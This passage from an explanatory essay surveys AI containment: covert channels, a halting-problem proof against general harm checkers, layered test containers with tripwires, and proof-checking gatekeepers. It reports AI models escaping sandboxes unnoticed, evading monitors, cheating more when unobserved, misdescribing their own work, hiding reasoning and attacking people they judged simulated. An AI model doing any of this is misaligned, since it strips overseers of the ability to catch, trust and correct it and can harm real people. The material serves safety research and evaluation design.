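The oracle might also use Lampson's covert channels. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. The timing of an answer can carry information too. If the guard can tell a thousand delays apart, the delay adds almost ten bits to a one-bit reply. Developers could prevent this by having simple software release every answer at a fixed time and hide everything else.

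The persuasion study gives some idea of how tight the limit would have to be. Over a whole conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words and the restricted one about 350. Yet the restricted AI kept about 70% of the persuasive effect, shifting opinions by 9.7 points instead of 13.8. Shortening the answers from pages to paragraphs would still leave the guard facing a persuader as good as a coached champion, while a one-bit answer would be too short to contain an argument.

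Even a single bit can do great harm if people have agreed to do something dangerous when the answer is yes. The number of bits limits how many different messages an oracle can send, but not what people will do after reading them. The main advantage of a very narrow channel is that people choose the possible actions beforehand and can leave out any they are not prepared to take.

Yampolskiy hoped confinement would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution, but he did not expect it to last. The trade-off is milder for containers used only for testing, such as those Babcock and colleagues describe, because examiners want to study the system and do not have to act on its advice.

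### What the halting problem rules out

Developers might want software, rather than a guard, to check whether an AI's next step would harm anyone and block it if so. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such checker can be right about every program.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a new program that predicted whether the new program itself would finish, and then did the opposite.

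The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that there is a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that works for any program *R* and input *D*. It always finishes, and returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" if it would not.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and run *T* in isolation so that it cannot harm anyone. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has finished, carries out an action that certainly harms people.
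3. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If *T* runs for ever, it never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with *T* and *I* as its input. It returns "true" exactly when *T* halts. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so there is no such function.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could carry out at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

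It may still be possible to contain a particular system, despite what the paper's title suggests. A program that prints one word and stops is plainly harmless. The paper itself notes that an undecidable problem can have answers in individual cases. One example it gives is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when the paper appeared nobody had settled the case of machines with five internal states. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled it with a computer-checked proof that the record holder from 1989 was the best.

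The theorem also allows for a checker that is sometimes too cautious. Software that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would never let a harmful one through, if its proofs and definition of harm were correct. It would wrongly block some harmless programs, and the theorem implies that no improvement could eliminate all such mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people will have to accept some error rate, however small, but those errors could all be false alarms. In practice, a checker this strict might block almost everything useful.

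Engineers can already prove properties of restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this will help with superintelligence, because a system meant to tackle epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. Their worry about how useful a restricted system would be is reasonable, but it isn't part of their proof. Some researchers hope to build powerful systems that are restricted enough for their properties to be proved.

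The paper also defines containment more strictly than most engineers would. Under this definition, people can contain a system only if they can block its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allow them otherwise. A physical barrier does not have to tell these cases apart. If an oracle's only connection to the outside is a wire that carries one bit a day, it can send at most 365 bits in 365 days. People can know this limit without predicting what the oracle's program will do.

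## Test containers and simulated worlds

A test container holds an AI system while researchers find out what it does, which is a narrower purpose than sealing an oracle so that people can keep using its answers. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy described what such a container would require in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They thought restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would be too burdensome for a project with competitors, so they looked for less burdensome barriers that would still make testing reasonably safe.

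### Why a test can be dangerous

Their argument applies even to an AI without sinister aims. In their example, developers train a very capable system to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Bros. The system finds the game's bugs and treats them as ordinary facts about its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code and set the score to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, the largest number the game can store for it. If the system did the same, then used a flaw in the software around the game to get a still higher score, it would have left two restricted environments and earned an enormous reward each time. It would then be running code on an ordinary server, and might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

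Babcock and colleagues inferred that systems with many different goals would behave similarly during testing. A system that knew people were testing it would probably try to pass, even if it lacked the quality they were testing for. It would also look for security flaws that let it control the test environment. Since developers learn about a system's abilities and motives mainly by testing it, they may have to test it before they know whether doing so is safe. The container therefore has to hold a system much more intelligent than developers expected.

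In 2016 this was speculation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later described four tests in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems, but a configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet, so there was no barrier for the models to break through.

### What the container has to guarantee

The 2016 design has six requirements:

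- Close every channel that the developers did not intend. The internet comes first, but the system might also communicate through radio interference from the hardware, or read deleted files that remain on the disk.
- Protect the records. The system must not control its own logs, and a programmer who inspects it must see the computation it really performed.
- Keep the alarms working, so that the system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
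- Make every run repeatable. Given the same inputs and the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, the system should do exactly the same thing again.
- Restore the hardware to its original condition after each test.
- Prevent tests that run at the same time from communicating with one another.

The requirements about channels address Lampson's worry, a program that leaks secrets. Most of the others exist to make the results trustworthy. A laboratory could seal a system perfectly and still learn nothing reliable if the system had written the log that researchers were reading. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a container mainly from existing parts.

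Any of those parts may have an undiscovered flaw, so they proposed nesting several. The innermost layer is the programming language, since a program written in a language with no instructions for using a network should not be able to use one. The next layers are an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Every layer had known weaknesses. Virtual machines, for instance, protected graphics processors, which do much of the computation in AI, less well than ordinary processors. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues asked for dissimilar layers, so that an AI would be less likely to get through all of them with one skill.

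### Alarms and their cost

Layers also give alarms time to work. A tripwire is an alarm that stops the system when it does something it has no reason to do, such as exploring parts of the computer unrelated to its task. Babcock and colleagues wanted to put tripwires in the outer layers, where they would be harder for a system that had broken through an inner layer to notice or avoid. They later added that an alarm might have to withhold details from the staff, presumably because the system could use those details to send them a manipulative message.

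Suppose an escape takes three separate breaches, and the alarms have a 70% chance of detecting each one. If the detections are independent, the system escapes undetected 2.7% of the time (0.3<sup>3</sup>), compared with 30% if a single breach is enough.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked how easily a monitor could catch misbehaving agents in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests. It found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. In one experiment, the researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less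 than 15% for earlier models.

Those percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so if it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The version tested was also a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is encouraging for the 2016 design because added layers are meant to make every escape complicated.

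A monitor can also read a model's reasoning, but models may write less of it down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Stronger containers are harder to work with. Babcock and colleagues called a measure light if it was no more trouble than adding a software library, medium if it noticeably slowed the work, and heavy if it severely reduced what people could do with the AI. They thought light containment was enough for research in 2016, but probably not for systems that could improve themselves. They also worried that researchers who found a container too awkward would disable an important part of it to get their work done. The AI Security Institute has since accepted a good deal of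 inconvenience. After an incident in its own tests, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs live and reconsidered its test design (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These measures were meant to hold an AI only temporarily. The 2017 guidelines suggest that developers are very unlikely to succeed on their first try at building a system that shares human values and accepts correction. A container would let them fail several times.

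### A closed-loop test, step by step

Suppose that researchers want to know how an agent behaves when a routine job goes wrong. They build a simulated company server and run the test like this:

1. **Simulated state.** The researchers load a saved copy of the server. Its disk is 97% full, and a notice says that nobody may delete recent backups. They ask the agent to bring the disk below 80%.
2. **Action.** The agent looks around and deletes a large folder with an old-looking name.
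3. **Updated state.** The simulation carries out the command. The disk falls to 78%, but the folder contained last month's payroll backup, and an error message appears. The agent reads it and acts again. It might report the mistake, try to recover the files or edit the log so that nobody finds out. This cycle repeats until the agent stops, runs out of time or sets off an alarm.
4. **Record.** Software outside the agent's reach saves every state, command and response.
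5. **Reset.** The researchers erase the server and restore the saved copy, so that the next run starts from exactly the same place.

The simulation computes the server's next state as *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the server's state at step *t*, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's action, and *F* is the rule by which the simulation responds. Examiners running an open-loop test would have marked the deletion as an error and moved on. They would not have seen whether the agent covered it up, because the agent has something to cover up only after making its own mistake.

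Repeatable runs let researchers investigate failures as well as count them. If the agent edits the log, they can replay the run up to the error message and change one thing, for example by adding a line about an auditor who reads the logs every morning. Comparing the two endings shows whether the agent hides mistakes only when it expects not to be caught.

The reset keeps test runs independent. If the agent could leave a note that survived the reset, the next run would begin with knowledge of the last one, and a hundred runs would no longer be a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

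### Agents raised in a world without computers

Another weakness of a test like this, however good its barriers are, is that the agent may realise the server isn't real. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed to prevent this by raising agents entirely inside simulated worlds. The agents would be born and usually die there, in historical or fantasy settings with no advanced technology. They would have no words for computation or simulation, so they could not suspect that they lived in a simulation.

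The simplest version would be a text game. A language model would describe the world, the agents would type what they wanted to do or say, and the model would describe the result. Later versions might look like the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be as detailed as the real world. Magic would replace technology, so researchers could see whether an agent was clever enough to discover powerful things and what it did with them.

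Panels of people would watch the agents and score how well they served one another's interests. The scores would never enter the simulated world, so the agents could not learn to please the judges. This would avoid a problem Wentworth saw with training on human ratings, which is that it favours whatever the raters overlook.

In the most ambitious test, one agent gains enough magical power to rule its world. It can give up its own life to resurrect and empower all the others, or keep its power permanently at their expense. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could observe a choice like this before it was too late. In Cannell's test, developers could observe it while they were still safe, provided that the agent believed its world was real.

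Realistic scenery isn't enough to keep up that belief. An agent that expected a god to reward it after death would have a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges would learn little from its good conduct. Cannell considered this a harder problem than escape. He wanted writers to give the worlds religions in which no god judges selfishness, and took some hope from Confucianism, in which the afterlife matters little. He thought escape very unlikely because talent is of little use without knowledge. He wrote that a genius born in a village in 400 BC would probably have been a farmer, and might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato.

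Today's leading models don't meet Cannell's condition, because they learned from internet text that discusses computers, simulations and AI testing. He advised against testing such a system in a simulation because a superhuman one might be difficult to contain and, more importantly in his view, its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test. Developers could train a new system without that text, but it would then lack most of the knowledge that people want from an AI.

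Cannell's solution was to test the design of a mind rather than the individual agent. Once a design had proved itself over many simulated lives, developers would train it once more for use in the real world. The weak point is this final training run, because it changes the training data, which Cannell himself says completely determines what an agent can do in practice. He hoped that tests at many scales would reveal regularities that developers could use to predict how a design would behave outside the simulation. His proposal makes the tests safer and their results more trustworthy, but it still relies on extrapolating to a more capable system.

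Realism also conflicts with safety, which was the main concern in Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022). A simulated world that more closely resembles ours gives better evidence of how an agent would behave here, but the agent could also learn more from it that might help it get out.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose the container holds, the resets work, and an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be at most about 5% (0.999<sup>3000</sup>). Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* clean runs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

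A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular agent could reach a million uses quickly. A company can restore a lost file, but a test that only supports a rate below 0.1% is almost useless for irreversible failures. To support a rate below one in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a failure. If each run took an hour, a thousand copies running continuously would need about four months, and the true rate could still be almost one in a million.

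The runs must also be independent, and they often won't be. Suppose the researchers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each of them 100 times. If the agent's conduct depends almost entirely on the scenario, they have closer to 30 pieces of evidence than 3,000, and the limit rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Thousands of extra runs of the same scenarios would barely help. The researchers would learn more from writing new scenarios, although that takes longer than rerunning old ones.

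### Whether a model behaves the same when it suspects a test

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. In 96% of runs in one of the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the runs in which it has no such suspicion provide evidence of how it behaves in use. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 runs, 120 would remain. If there were no failures in those 120, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.5%, or 25,000 failures per million uses. That is 25 times the limit that the full 3,000 runs seemed to support.

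This is probably too pessimistic. A model may consider whether it is in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe that it is and carry on as usual. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should do the latter. It may raise the suspicion openly, but should act as though the consequences could be real. Developers need to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour.

Anthropic has measured part of this by examining the models' internal workings during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that readers cannot tell from these figures whether the models behaved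 better or worse as a result, or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The experiment took a couple of days and tried one sentence in one environment, and the sentence may have worked partly as a reminder to behave, but every developer could make this simple comparison on a large scale.

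peralice nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 seemed almost unbelievably honest across a wider set of tests, and the few runs that the automatic graders had marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the graders. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated in simulation a test in which an earlier model had tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people, so we can't assume it would have left real people alone. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important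 evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that harms people whenever it can persuade itself that they don't exist is dangerous outside tests too.

All this makes Anthropic's latest containment results hard to interpret. In November 2026 the company reported that Mythos 5.2 had a lower tendency to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This may well be a real improvement from better training, but a model that had become better at recognising the sandbox as a test would produce the same result. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had already disagreed in October about which of these explained the better behaviour of newer models (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*).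 Running the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests would help settle the question. Even if the improvement is real, a secure barrier is needed because the model may still try to escape.

### Why tests cannot set an upper limit on ability

A capability evaluation is meant to measure the most a model can do, which is harder to establish than how often it misbehaves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set only a lower limit on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools.

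GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a standard test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had taken the 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

How much this matters depends on the danger. To assess misuse, examiners have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, and they can gain an advantage by testing it without safeguards and keeping the weights secret. To assess a misaligned system acting alone, they would have to be as good as the system at using its abilities. The system might also fail tests on purpose. Developers can bring out a hidden ability by training the model on examples of the task. This requires examples, as Barnett and Thiergart point out,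 and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no person has yet invented.

Developers often hope that weaker abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. This works if the weaker ability comes first and the gap between the two is longer than the interval between tests. But a single advance could bring both at once. This argument, from Barnett and Thiergart at MIRI, is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's claim that weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones.

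Developers have since taken up parts of this criticism. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how its testers bring out a model's full ability, and on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. Evaluators also rely on more than test scores. METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. It based this judgment on tests, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of the company's researchers. Consulting the developer is sensible because people who have worked with a model for weeks may know of failures that no test covers, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on what the company tells them.

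The main objection still stands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning strong abilities that they can conceal. It acknowledges that these abilities may be stronger than the company believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that test awareness may be more common than the company thinks. Anthropic's conclusion that the limit on these abilities is low enough is a reasoned judgement, which is weaker than a measurement. Barnett and Thiergart had raised much the same problems two years earlier. Their criticism applies to any method that infers what a system can do from what people have seen it do, so some researchers want to replace at least part of the testing with mathematical proof.

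## Safeguarded AI: proofs and a gatekeeper built into the system

The most developed proposal of this kind would block an AI system's actions until software had checked a mathematical proof that they were safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such designs. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They compare today's AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to be able to quantify risk in the same way and state the assumptions behind the figure.

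The halting-problem proof shows that no checker can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it is harmful. This doesn't rule out Safeguarded AI, because designers can build systems whose safety they know how to prove and refuse to run anything else.

### How an action gets approved

The design has six parts:

1. **World model.** People, with help from AI, write a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. It need only cover what matters for safety in the job at hand, and it should include its own uncertainty.
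2. **Safety specification.** They state precisely which outcomes are forbidden, or how improbable they must be. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example: the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000.
3. **Plan.** An AI that nobody has to trust proposes what to do.
4. **Proof.** The same AI, or another one, looks for a proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model.
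5. **Gatekeeper.** A simple program checks every step of the proof and lets the plan go ahead only if the proof is valid. (It has nothing to do with the human "Gatekeeper" in Yudkowsky's game.)
6. **Fallback controller.** If no valid proof arrives in time, a simple controller takes over. It does nothing useful except keep the system safe. In one version, the gatekeeper checks before every action that the fallback could still rescue the system afterwards.

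The fallback is necessary because switching a system off can be dangerous, as it would be with a self-driving car on a motorway.

The design relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect thoroughly. An invalid proof will fail the check even if the AI that wrote it is deceptive or impossible to understand. Developers therefore don't need to have solved alignment for the planning AI. They still need an ordinary container around that AI, because the gatekeeper controls only what passes through it. An AI that broke into the computer running the gatekeeper could bypass it.

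Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of verifying safety from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and only the top three levels give what they consider strong guarantees. At level 9, the true chance of failure can't exceed the stated one, provided the world model is right.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres and now contains 600. An AI controls the pump that fills it, and an open outlet valve drains 30 litres a minute. Each minute, there is an independent 1% chance that a surge from another pipe adds 100 litres. The world model contains only these facts. The safety specification requires the chance of an overflow in the next ten minutes to be below 0.01%.

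The AI proposes to pump in 40 litres a minute. The tank would then gain 10 litres a minute and contain 700 litres at the end. Three surges would fill it exactly to the brim, so it can overflow only if there are at least four. There are 210 ways to choose four minutes out of ten, and the chance of a surge in all four is 0.01<sup>4</sup>, or one in 100 million. The chance of an overflow is therefore at most 210 in 100 million, or about two in a million. The gatekeeper checks the arithmetic in this proof and lets the plan go ahead.

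If the AI had proposed 60 litres a minute, two surges would have been enough to cause an overflow. The chance of that would have been about 0.43%, so no valid proof could have existed. The fallback controller would have stopped the pump and left the valve open.

Now suppose that the valve has jammed shut, which the world model does not allow for. The approved plan adds 40 litres a minute and nothing drains away, so the tank is full after ten minutes and a single surge makes it overflow. The proof is still valid, but the real risk is nearly a thousand times the limit:

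| Pump rate (litres a minute) | Outlet valve | Level after ten minutes without surges (litres) | Surges needed to overflow | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Open | 700 | 4 | 0.0002% |
| 60 | Open | 900 | 2 | 0.43% |
| 40 | Jammed shut | 1,000 | 1 | 9.6% |

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, which would work here. After one minute, the model predicts 610 litres, or 710 if there has been a surge. The gauge reads 640, which matches neither prediction, so the monitor hands control to the fallback, which stops the pump. The fallback can't drain the tank either, but with the pump off the tank overflows only after four surges. These take 400 minutes on average, so someone probably has time to repair the valve. If the gauge had also jammed, the monitor would not have detected the error.

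The engineers could instead have written a more cautious model, in which the valve may be open or shut and the proof must hold in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, since nobody can predict exactly what they will do. The cautious model would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have lowered the maximum pumping rate that meets the specification from 40 litres a minute, when the valve is certain to be open, to 10, when it may be shut.

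They also give a formula for a model that may be wrong in ways nobody has listed. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* in each step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model has at least a (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of being safe in reality over *n* steps. With an error chance of 0.1% a minute, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for ten minutes is only about 99%. To guarantee a risk below one in 10,000 over the same ten minutes, the engineers would need an error chance of about one in 100,000 a minute.

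That figure has to come from experience with valves and gauges, not from a proof, so the method still depends on statistical evidence from tests. But the tests are now mostly of the environment rather than the AI, which is an advantage because an AI, unlike a valve, might behave better when it is being tested.

### Whether anyone can describe the world well enough

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that models of real systems will nearly always leave out something that matters, because proofs apply to symbols and the physical world never matches the symbols exactly. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs would not cause its software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars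 missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

Proofs about living things are harder still. One example in the 2024 paper is a system that would prove that a DNA sequence carries little risk of harm. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do damage. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

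One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious claim than the paper makes. To prove that a machine can't produce certain known pathogens, engineers need a list of those pathogens, not a simulated human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, and the paper proposes it. But the paper also suggests screening for anything that might damage human health, and a list would not catch a new virus.

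Harm is also difficult to define. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and what they do with it, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. They add that a simple substitute definition may match people's judgement in normal situations but not when a powerful system is trying to satisfy that definition. They would use several specifications at once and begin with narrow jobs, such as keeping a drone within a safe area.

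They have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. The second is that an AI could seize control only by making complicated plans that work reliably, so if AI can become that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. The first reply is convincing. The second overlooks that an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan that might cause harm.

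Another commenter described a case in which the environment is only software. Suppose an AI writes a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database on the internet, and those messages happen to trigger an undiscovered flaw. To prove that the program is harmless, the gatekeeper would need a model of every system the program might contact, including their unknown flaws. This objection matters a great deal for containing agents, since breaking into other people's computers is one of the main things a container has to prevent.

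Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, gave a partial answer in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He wants engineers to redesign the systems an AI might attack so that they come with their own proofs. If the database provably had no such flaw, the AI's messages could not exploit it. He admitted that the transition would be very difficult because older systems would remain vulnerable. Another participant pointed out that an unaligned AI might build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, beyond any protected system, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge".

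Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they receive is the one the proof describes. The machine may contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would be useful only with intensive and continuous inspection.

### What cheaper proofs change

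Finding proofs used to be a serious obstacle too. In 2024, even simple guarantees about ordinary software took a great deal of highly specialised work. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude and consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

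People had to trust the checker and confirm that the statement it had verified was the Riemann hypothesis, but they didn't have to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. A gatekeeper would work the same way, so the worry that nobody could find the necessary proofs is now much weaker.

But the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and mathematicians agree on exactly what it says. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an electricity grid, let alone a chatbot, to be safe. The mathematics results do not contradict Dickson, who had accepted that AI would help with proofs but argued that the world model and the specification would remain difficult.

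A more capable AI may make a careless specification more dangerous. If the only rule is that the tank must not overflow, the AI could drain the water into a neighbour's cellar and correctly prove that it followed the rule. Dalrymple argues that proofs are much harder for AI systems to cheat on than tests, because a proof must cover every case and a test covers only some. This holds only for the property that people wrote down, which in this example doesn't rule out flooding the cellar.

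Proofs that are easy to produce also make it more practical to replace part of an AI with an ordinary program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's method and rewrote it as a short program, and a verifier then proved that the program could add any numbers, including ones that were not in the network's training data. He called this a toy example. He also argued that the law should ban AGI without numerical limits on its risk, much as it bans drugs that lack them.

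### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into developing these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned three strands of work. Researchers would build a language and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to adapt leading AI models to the task. Other teams would then use a gatekeeper in a real setting, such as an electricity grid, a supply chain or a clinical trial.

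Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would persuade rival companies and governments to use powerful AI only with such guarantees. In his simplified model, they could have reason to agree if doing so made it safe to use superhuman AI freely within 15 years and the safeguarded systems produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory and some early applications. One of these, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), aimed to provide numerical guarantees for AI that manages business processes. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

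In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would probably learn most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA later dropped its planned call for projects using gatekeepers in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but now considered that hope disproved.

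Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new direction in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moves the £18 million to the software tools and says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She also accepts much of Dickson's case about where the difficulty lies. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving things, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme helps people examine them. She also agrees that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in question.

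ARIA has therefore not yet tested its original claim, that a gatekeeper can let a powerful AI run something valuable in the physical world with a guaranteed limit on the risk. The new plan is closer to Omohundro's suggestion of protecting the systems that an AI might attack, and it helps even if the attacker's AI has no gatekeeper. Some evidence also supports this approach. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

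By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. According to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the funding, a separate team will try to break into each verified system. This is a good check on the proofs' assumptions, because an attacker who can't defeat a proof will look for something the model left out. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

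### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, called "Scientist AI", which tries to remove the AI's goals instead of checking its plans. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would try to explain the world but would not pursue aims in it. It resembles the sealed oracle, but its safety is supposed to come mainly from how developers train it and less from the box around it.

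People could use a Scientist AI for research or as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This would do the same job as a gatekeeper, but with an estimate instead of a proof. The estimate could cover harms that people can describe only in ordinary words, so nobody would have to define harm exactly.

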